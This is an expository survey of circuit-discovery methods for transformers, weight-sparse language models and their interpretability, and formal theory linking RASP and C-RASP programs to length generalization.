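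ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges on the task with the dates of wars. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

ACDC was less dependable in other settings. On two models compiled by Tracr, it did poorly when it replaced activations with values from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, probably because zero means "absent" in a compiled model. It also tended to miss heads that lower the score of the right answer. It never recovered these heads when success was measured by the model's preference for the right name, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when success was measured by KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues caution that the manual circuits they used as a standard may contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

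Testing edges in sequence also makes the result depend on the order. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one does little harm, so ACDC may delete whichever it tests first and keep the other. The order affected the outcome in one of the ACDC experiments.

The running time grows with the number of edges, so the method is too slow for large models. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when some quantity changes slightly, and software can compute the gradients for all the edges together. However, the estimates are often poor, and they ignore how removing one edge changes the importance of another.

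### Edge Pruning: training all the masks together

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge a mask and trained all the masks at once while keeping the model's own weights frozen. The input to node $i$ becomes

$$
x_i=\sum_{j\ \text{before}\ i}\Big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\Big)
$$

where $y_j$ is the output of the earlier node $j$ on the actual input, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the counterfactual input, and $z_{ji}$ is the mask. A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, 0 ablates it, and 0.5 blends the two values equally. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while removing a target share of the edges. If $s$ is the share removed so far and $t$ the target, the penalty is $\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$, and the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ grow while the masks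 lag behind. In the GPT-2 experiments the target rose steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps.

Masks between 0 and 1 would not define a circuit, so the method pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. During training, it draws each mask at random from an adjustable distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. After training, it rounds any values in between to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also found it hard to remove a very large share of the edges with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node, which can remove all of that node's outgoing edges at once.

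The method needs a lot of memory because every node reads its own blend of earlier outputs. In an ordinary transformer, all the nodes in a layer read the same running total. Here the software has to store each output separately instead of just their sum, as Friedman and colleagues did in Transformer Programs.

Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the graphs of two Tracr models, one for reversing a list and one for `frac_prevs`. ACDC had already passed the same test using zero ablation, so this result meets the minimum standard Lindner and colleagues recommended but doesn't show an advantage. Edge Pruning did show an advantage on GPT-2 small. The table compares the methods on indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, after each had removed about 96.6% of the edges. Running times are for one Nvidia H100 GPU.

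| Method | Divergence (200 examples) | Time | Divergence (100,000 examples) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only Edge Pruning's circuits were better than guessing. Edge Pruning's running time barely rose with more data because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. On the same task, an Edge Pruning circuit matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit that had more than 2.65 times as many edges. The gap was much smaller on tasks with a single template or only two possible answers, where testing edges separately seems to be good enough. Repeated runs produced equally faithful circuits with partly different edges.

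Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights and about 3.87 million edges. They prompted the model to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", using either an instruction or three solved examples, and found a separate circuit for each kind of prompt.

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with solved examples |
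|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Solved-examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit kept less than 0.04% of the full model's edges and came within three percentage points of its accuracy on the circuit's own kind of prompt, but gave a different answer from the full model on about one expression in ten. The two circuits share 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, but the lower accuracy of these edges alone shows that they are not the whole mechanism. Each run found one circuit for one task and took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours.

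### Uniform gradient sampling

Gradients describe small changes, whereas removing an edge is a large one. Li and Janson's search method, uniform gradient sampling, bridges this gap. Let $a$ be the mixing coefficient of one edge, with $a=1$ for an intact edge and $a=0$ for an ablated one, and let $L(a)$ be the loss while the rest of the circuit stays fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

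$$
\int_0^1 L'(a)\,da = L(1)-L(0)
$$

The left-hand side is the average gradient when $a$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the right-hand side is the full effect of keeping the edge instead of removing it. Averaging the gradients at randomly drawn values of $a$ therefore gives an estimate of the full effect.

If the loss is $L(a)=(1-a)^2$, removing the edge (changing $a$ from 1 to 0) raises the loss from 0 to 1, so keeping the edge has an effect of $0-1=-1$. The gradient is $L'(a)=-2(1-a)$, which equals −2 at $a=0$, −1 at $a=0.5$ and 0 at $a=1$. Its average from $a=0$ to $a=1$ is −1, which is the true effect. A method that used only the gradient of the intact model would wrongly estimate the effect as 0.

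When the loss is the divergence from the model's own predictions, the intact model has the lowest possible loss, so the gradient there is zero for every edge. Plain attribution methods therefore have to use a different measure, such as the difference between two logits.

Ablating each edge separately would also give its full effect, but would take one run per edge. Gradients are available for all edges at once, provided that the edges do not interfere too much with one another's estimates. Li and Janson limit this interference by blending only some of the edges at a time. Each edge $k$ has a trainable probability $\theta_k$ of belonging to the circuit. In each run, its coefficient is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability $\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$, and is otherwise exactly 0 or 1. An edge with $\theta_k=0.5$ is blended 25% of the time, and one with $\theta_k=0.9$ only 9% of the time,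 so the method gathers the most information about edges with probabilities near 0.5. Training raises $\theta_k$ if keeping the edge reduces the loss by more than a fixed penalty per edge, and lowers it otherwise. In the example above, the edge would be kept at any penalty below 1. Nearly all the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1.

On indirect object identification with counterfactual ablation, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges. Uniform gradient sampling also did better than masks drawn from the kind of distribution that Edge Pruning uses. It can train the constants for optimal ablation alongside the probabilities. ACDC cannot do this in practice, because the best constants depend on the circuit and would need retraining for every candidate. With optimal ablation,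 circuits of 1,000 edges had a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation and 62% lower than with mean ablation.

### How the methods compare

Each group had chosen its own tasks and measures, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a common benchmark. For a circuit $C$ and full model $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$
f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}
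$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the counterfactual input's answer, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the full model. They calculate $f$ for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and take the average distance from 1, so a score of 0 is best. The last column of the table uses a different test, on a model that they trained to follow a known circuit. It shows how reliably a method ranks the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

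| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

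Attribution with integrated gradients did best on average across all the tasks and models. It averages gradients from several points between the original input and the counterfactual one, an approach similar to uniform gradient sampling. It also ran on Llama-3.1 8B, whereas uniform gradient sampling needed too much memory for the benchmark's two larger models. The comparison did not include ACDC or Edge Pruning. Ablating each edge separately did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, perhaps because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples, or because the edges' separate effects do not predict the effect of removing many together.

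Circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored better than those found with mean or optimal ablation. This does not settle which ablation is best, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained the optimal constants before finding the circuit, whereas Li and Janson had trained the two together.

The benchmark's score also depends little on circuits small enough to read. It is an average over all circuit sizes, so circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges account for nine-tenths of it. In GPT-2 small, a 100-edge circuit has only 0.3% of the edges.

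*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) made a more useful comparison for this purpose by counting the edges each method needs to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, on a measure based on KL divergence. ACDC needed between 67 and 502 edges on nine of ten GPT-2 behaviours, but never reached the target on the tenth, naming a country's capital. Attribution with integrated gradients needed only about 100 edges on three behaviours, but between 700 and 3,000 on the others, and sometimes missed the target even with that many. ACDC's circuits were smaller, but finding them took thousands of runs of the model per behaviour. Khadka also trained an agent to remove edges by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It found faithful circuits for behaviours that were not in its training, though most were larger than ACDC's.

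### From a circuit to a program

A circuit does not specify what its nodes compute. The edges that let GPT-2 choose a year later than 1517 could equally well belong to a model with different weights that chooses an earlier one. Similarly, an edge into a head's query input shows that an earlier node affects where the head reads, but not whether the head looks for an equal token, the preceding position or something else. Conmy and colleagues automated only the search for circuits and left the interpretation to the researcher, as did Khadka three years later.

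Interpretation is hard even when a circuit is very sparse. In CodeLlama's circuit for solved examples, Bhaskar and colleagues described only one pair of heads. In an expression such as "True or False", one head attends from the operator to the value before it. The other attends from the second value to the operator and uses the first head's result. They suggest that the pair computes the expression's value, but they did not test this. More than a thousand other edges remained unexplained.

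Circuits often fit only one template and length, partly because of how researchers ablate. Counterfactual ablation replaces values position by position, so the paired prompts must line up. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" after "is". The extra word shifts every later word by one place, so most positions receive a value computed for a different word. Optimal ablation can avoid this by using the same constant at every position.

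The circuit also depends on whether the graph separates token positions. In position-aware circuit discovery, each component has a separate node at each token position, so researchers can see, for example, that a head matters only at the second name in a sentence. But a 15-token prompt multiplies the number of nodes by 15, and the resulting circuit has no clear meaning for a prompt of another length. A graph without positions applies to any length, but researchers have to keep or remove each edge at all positions at once, even if it matters at only one. Neither kind of graph contains a rule for choosing positions in a new input, which a RASP program has to state in the condition of every `select`.

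## Training language models with sparse weights, 2025 to 2026

An attention head in GPT-2 small has about 200,000 weights and an MLP has about 4.7 million, so a circuit made of whole heads and MLPs leaves most of the computation unexplained. Splitting these parts into single neurons helps little in an ordinary model, where each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained language models from scratch with nearly all the weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, and spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

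### Training and pruning

The models follow the general design of GPT-2, usually with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, and are trained to predict Python code. (A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream, or of a head's queries, keys or values.) After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, including the embeddings, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. One exception to this rule is a dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store the frequencies of token pairs.

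In these models, a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it closes a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In another, it follows a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

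For each task they froze the model and trained a mask for every node:

$$
\min_{\tau}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\tau_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $\tau_i$ is the trainable number that determines the mask $m_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a node. A node with a mask of 0 always outputs its average over the whole pretraining text. A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the optimizer uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

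This objective rewards a circuit only for getting the task right, so it doesn't require the circuit to work as the full model does. Edge Pruning instead rewards a circuit for making the same predictions as the full model.

### How one model closes a string

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. Given `print("hello`, the model should continue with `")`. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and nine edges that does this almost perfectly.

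OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit in which two residual channels carry the embedding of the opening token, one for single quotes and one for double quotes. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. The "quote detector" (channel 985) is positive for both `("` and `('`, while the "quote type classifier" (channel 460) is positive for `("` and negative for `('`. Each neuron writes its result to its own residual channel.

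In layer 10, head 82 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the quote type to the end of the prompt. It writes the result to residual channel 83, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative value favours `')`. On this description, four of the edges lead into the two neurons, two lead out of them, two lead into the key and the value, and one leads out of the head.

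Such a circuit is close to a program. With `type` equal to 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, two lines of RASP express it:

```
opening = select(is_quote, True, ==)
closing = aggregate(opening, type)
```

Gao and colleagues also checked the explanation on ordinary code. Channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although they chose this channel as an unusually clear example. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which are not used in this task.

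The circuit for nested lists computes an average, much like Tracr's `frac_prevs`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the result exceeds a threshold. This explanation predicts two mistakes. The average should fall below the threshold in a very long nested list, and it should rise above the threshold in a flat list if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. The model made both mistakes, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Because the long lists caused errors in the unpruned model too, they are better evidence about its mechanism than the circuit's accuracy on the task.

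Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day. They also had to simplify the circuit for nested lists manually, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They could only partly explain the circuit for the task with sets and strings. In their account, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the variable is defined, and a later head uses the name to look up the type.

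### Smaller circuits and less capable models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. They tested whether each circuit was sufficient by ablating the rest of the model, and whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit. Removing the circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance.

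In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both circuit size and predictions by enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which leaves fewer connections per neuron and more choice about where to put them. But they had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

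Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors reach full speed only when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered across its matrices. On an H100, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train frontier models this way. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that larger models share.

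### Linking sparse models to dense ones

A sparse model could also help explain an existing dense model if researchers could translate between the two. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

One part of the training loss measures how accurately the bridges translate. The other parts penalize hybrid runs whose predictions differ from the dense model's. In a hybrid run, one model performs the first few steps, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes. Two four-layer models have eight places to switch, which allows hundreds of mixtures, so Gao and colleagues trained only on runs that switch once.

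The researchers tested the bridges by editing the sparse model. For a double-quoted string, they changed one channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string, translated the change with a bridge, and added it to the dense model's residual stream. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True` and add a colon, had a weaker effect. The translated edits evidently act along directions that influence the dense model's choices, but these preliminary tests don't establish that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps as the sparse model.

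In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two mostly zero matrices, instead of training a sparse model. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, and researchers can ablate this unit like any other node. Yan and colleagues find $A$ and $B$ by fixing the number of nonzero entries and minimizing the error in the layer's output on a small sample of text.

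Yan and colleagues applied the method to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. Replacing all 48 required further training of the nonzero entries, because the small errors from each matrix add up. When replacements were equally accurate, the method's circuits usually needed fewer edges than those of rival methods. But each circuit was scored against the approximate model it came from, so a good score alone doesn't show that the circuit describes the original model accurately.

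### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A pruning method that rewards correct answers might find a way to do the task that the model itself doesn't use. Drori (2026) reported evidence that this happens in a LessWrong post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained three sparse models and a dense one on simple stories, each with two layers and at most 1.4 million nonzero weights. The tasks were to match a pronoun to a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he"), to match a pronoun to the first of two names, and to choose between a question mark and a full stop.

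Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, though on the punctuation task only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested in four ways whether they matched the models they came from:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the right answers so that "when" had to follow a sentence about a woman and "is" a sentence about a man. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real pronoun task. The model had no reason to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task.
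- **Attention patterns.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token and still found the gender, because the only values left in the circuit were active on names and almost silent elsewhere.
- **The roles of nodes.** One node was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning.
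- **New inputs.** Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could solve these by matching the first name, as the task intends, or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these circuits followed that rule and failed.

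Normalization explains some of the mismatch. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalization then scales up whatever is left. If ten nodes each contribute a little to the right answer, a circuit can keep just one of them, and normalization amplifies its contribution. When Drori fixed the scaling at the original model's values, the circuits became much larger. One model's circuits then did better on the same-gender sentences, but a smaller model's circuits did worse, so fixing the scaling is not enough to make circuits faithful.

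Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori set pruned nodes to zero in all the tests, having found that this usually gave much smaller circuits than fixing them at their average (mean ablation). Drori later acknowledged that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. In a comment on the post, one reader was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning. Another reader proposed letting an adversary restore some of the discarded nodes, choosing the most harmful, so that a circuit that works only because the discarded nodes are all absent would fail.

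The critique therefore concerns the pruning method, as Drori says, not sparse training. It also doesn't refute the account of the quote circuit, because Gao and colleagues checked what channel 83 does in ordinary code. The circuits for their other tasks have less support. The necessity test shows that the model uses a circuit's nodes, but not that it uses them the way the circuit does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's output with any value it takes on other text.

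### Explaining single weights

Pruning for a task would be unnecessary if researchers could explain each weight across all the text a model handles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how often a weight can be explained this way. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these to another language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash. This second model wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

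To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and then everywhere except where $f$ is false:

$$
\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad
\text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}
$$

$L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ are the losses with the weight restored only where $f$ is true and only where $f$ is false. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where $f$ is true reduces that increase to 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it where $f$ is false reduces the increase only to 0.00036, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions.

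The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training text. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test.

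Single weights were sometimes more informative than whole neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded to numbers, and several of its nine input weights handled numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. One weight in the quote circuit scored −0.98 when the function used only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on the tokens before it.

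Most nonzero weights had no reliable explanation, even in the sparse models. Some may depend on things the functions could not easily express, such as a word's meaning or whether a string is still open. A successful function describes only when a weight matters, but a program would also have to specify what the weight contributes to the computation.

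## The conjecture that generalizing transformers run short programs, 2023 to 2025

Separately, researchers studied transformers' answers rather than their internals and predicted which transformers might contain a short program. The evidence came from length generalization, which means staying accurate on inputs longer than any seen in training. A model can do well on the lengths it was trained on by learning tricks that work only for those lengths. If it has learned a procedure that is correct for every length, it should keep working on longer inputs.

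Transformers pass this test on some tasks and fail it on others that look no harder. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks:

| Task | Short program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
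| Copy a string without repeated tokens | yes | trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | yes | trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of only two kinds of token | no | failed |
| Add decimal numbers | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | no | no better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

To a person, copying "abab" is no harder than copying "acdb", and parity seems simpler than sorting.

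### The conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed that the difference depends on how easily a transformer can represent a solution. They defined RASP-L, a "learnable" subset of RASP. RASP-L programs use only small integers. They can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index. The models learn a separate embedding for each position, so an operation like halving, learned on 20 positions, need not work on 50.

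The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs when three conditions hold: a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is a short RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs. Variety mattered in practice, since models trained to count using sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

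The researchers also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. For parity, they labelled every bit and let the model write down the running answer after each 1. The model then had to update the answer only once per step, which a short program can do. All the models trained this way on up to 40 bits were perfect on 50 bits. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the model write the answer backwards, so that each carry depended on what it had just written. Most runs were perfect on 50-digit numbers once the training length exceeded 40. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, models did worse if they had to write intermediate steps that no short program could produce.

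These interventions are better evidence than the original seven results, because a theory fitted to known successes and failures may not predict new ones. But the conjecture leaves "short" undefined. Addition with labelled digits in the normal order has a much longer RASP-L program, yet models generalized on it after the researchers included more examples with long chains of carries. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so failing to find a program for a task did not prove that none existed.

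### A version with a proof

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealized learner. Let $f$ be the task and $U_n$ the set of transformers with room for $n$ tokens that match $f$ exactly on every input up to length $n/2$. The learner picks one of the simplest transformers in this set, $T_n$, whose complexity score $\mathcal{R}$ is within $1/n$ of the lowest in the set.

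The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends on position alone. This penalty discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

The theorem covers tasks that one fixed transformer-like algorithm can solve at every length. The algorithm may use positions only through relations over a bounded distance, such as "the preceding token", and through repeating patterns, such as odd and even positions. For these tasks there is some length $N_0$ beyond which every $T_n$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. In the proof, the learner can choose among only finitely many algorithms because $\mathcal{R}$ stays bounded. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some finite length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule them all out.

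Real training differs from this in several ways. The learner trains on every input up to length $n/2$, whereas a real model trains on a sample. The learner also finds a nearly optimal solution, which gradient descent may not do. Ordinary training doesn't include the penalty on attention, although Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that random initialization has a similar effect in wide models. The theorem applies to transformers with a learned embedding for each position or with no position embeddings. If the embeddings are learned, the model's internal computation must stay the same when the whole input moves along the context window. The proof gives no value for $N_0$.

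### Counting programs

Huang, Yang and colleagues used C-RASP, a dialect of RASP based on counting, to show which tasks qualify. A C-RASP program can test which token is at a position, combine conditions with "and" and "not", count the positions so far that satisfy a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. An extended version also allows the two uses of position described above. Every C-RASP program meets the theorem's requirements.

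The following program, lightly rewritten from theirs, checks whether brackets are balanced:

```
opens(i)    = number of j ≤ i where token(j) is "("
closes(i)   = number of j ≤ i where token(j) is ")"
bad(i)      = opens(i) < closes(i)
n_bad(i)    = number of j ≤ i where bad(j)
balanced(i) = (n_bad(i) = 0) and (opens(i) = closes(i))
```

The answer is the value of `balanced` at the last position. For the input "())(", the program computes:

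| Position | Token | opens | closes | bad | n_bad | balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | F | 0 | F |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | F | 0 | T |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | **T** | 1 | F |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | F | 1 | **F** |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because a bracket closes too early at position 3. A transformer can perform the same check. A head that attends equally to all positions so far can average the markers for "(" and ")". This gives the two counts divided by the same number, and an MLP can compare them. A head in the next layer can then detect earlier violations.

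### Why parity and repeated copying are hard

C-RASP programs can easily count the 1s in a string, but it is hard for them to tell whether the count is even. When a program that does not use positions runs on a string of only 1s, each of its conditions eventually becomes always true or always false as the string gets longer. From then on, the number of positions where a condition holds either grows by one with each added 1 or stops growing. Comparing sums of such counts therefore amounts to comparing two straight lines, which cross at most once. So beyond some length the program's answer never changes, while the parity of the string alternates with each added 1.

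Access to odd and even positions would solve this special case, since the last position of an all-1s string shows its parity, but it wouldn't solve parity in general. Inserting 0s can space the 1s far apart and place them all at the same point of any repeating pattern the program uses. Positions then carry no information about the number of 1s, and the earlier argument applies again.

Copying a string with repeated tokens fails for a different reason. If no token occurs twice, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the current token and output whatever followed it. In "abaab", however, an "a" can be followed by either "b" or "a", so the model has to keep track of its place. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm covered by their theorem can copy arbitrary strings. With limited precision and limited use of position, attention can distinguish only a fixed number of groups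 among the tokens of the original string. Later positions receive only a count and a sum of values from each group. For a string of $N$ tokens, this is a multiple of $\log N$ bits, but an arbitrary string of two kinds of token contains $N$ bits. Addition is at least as hard as copying, because adding 0 to a number means copying it.

### Testing the predictions

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained models on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150, on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize). They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right at every step. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Of the 17 languages, the models generalized to longer inputs only on the 13 with programs.

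One of the four only requires the model to tell whether the last non-filler symbol was a "b". A finite-state machine can do this trivially, but C-RASP cannot express it. Models did generalize on brackets nested up to 12 deep, which are much harder by older measures of complexity. The role of position also matched the theory. Copying without repeats needs the relation "preceding token", and models generalized on this task only when they had position embeddings.

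The researchers chose each model's size and training settings based on performance at lengths up to 100, so only the results on lengths 101 to 150 are a held-out test. The theorem also does not guarantee the observed failures, because it does not rule out generalization from length 50 to 100 on a task outside its scope, though an extended version implies failure if the test inputs are long enough relative to the training inputs.

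### What theory added in 2025 and 2026

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) made the link between programs and transformers more precise. It proved that C-RASP programs with $k$ nested levels of counting can do exactly the same tasks as a certain kind of fixed-precision transformer with $k$ layers, and that each extra level makes new tasks possible. The bracket program has two levels, so two layers are enough to run it. In the paper's experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers a task needed.

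*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. Previously, someone had to find a program for each language or prove that none exists. The procedure separates the task of recognizing strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" from the task of recognizing strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The two tasks look almost identical, but transformers generalize very differently on them.

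Other researchers tried to calculate how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first bounds, for restricted transformers with one or two layers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the required length for C-RASP programs with one level of counting grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program.

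A sufficient training length $N_0$ exists for C-RASP programs, but no formula can calculate it from program size in general, as Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. Programs with two levels of counting can encode polynomial equations by using the number of times each letter occurs as the value of a variable. Such a program accepts a string only if the letter counts solve the equation. If one could calculate $N_0$, one could test every string up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can do this for all equations. For a weaker form of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed precision throughout, a computable bound exists, but it grows exponentially with program size in the worst case.

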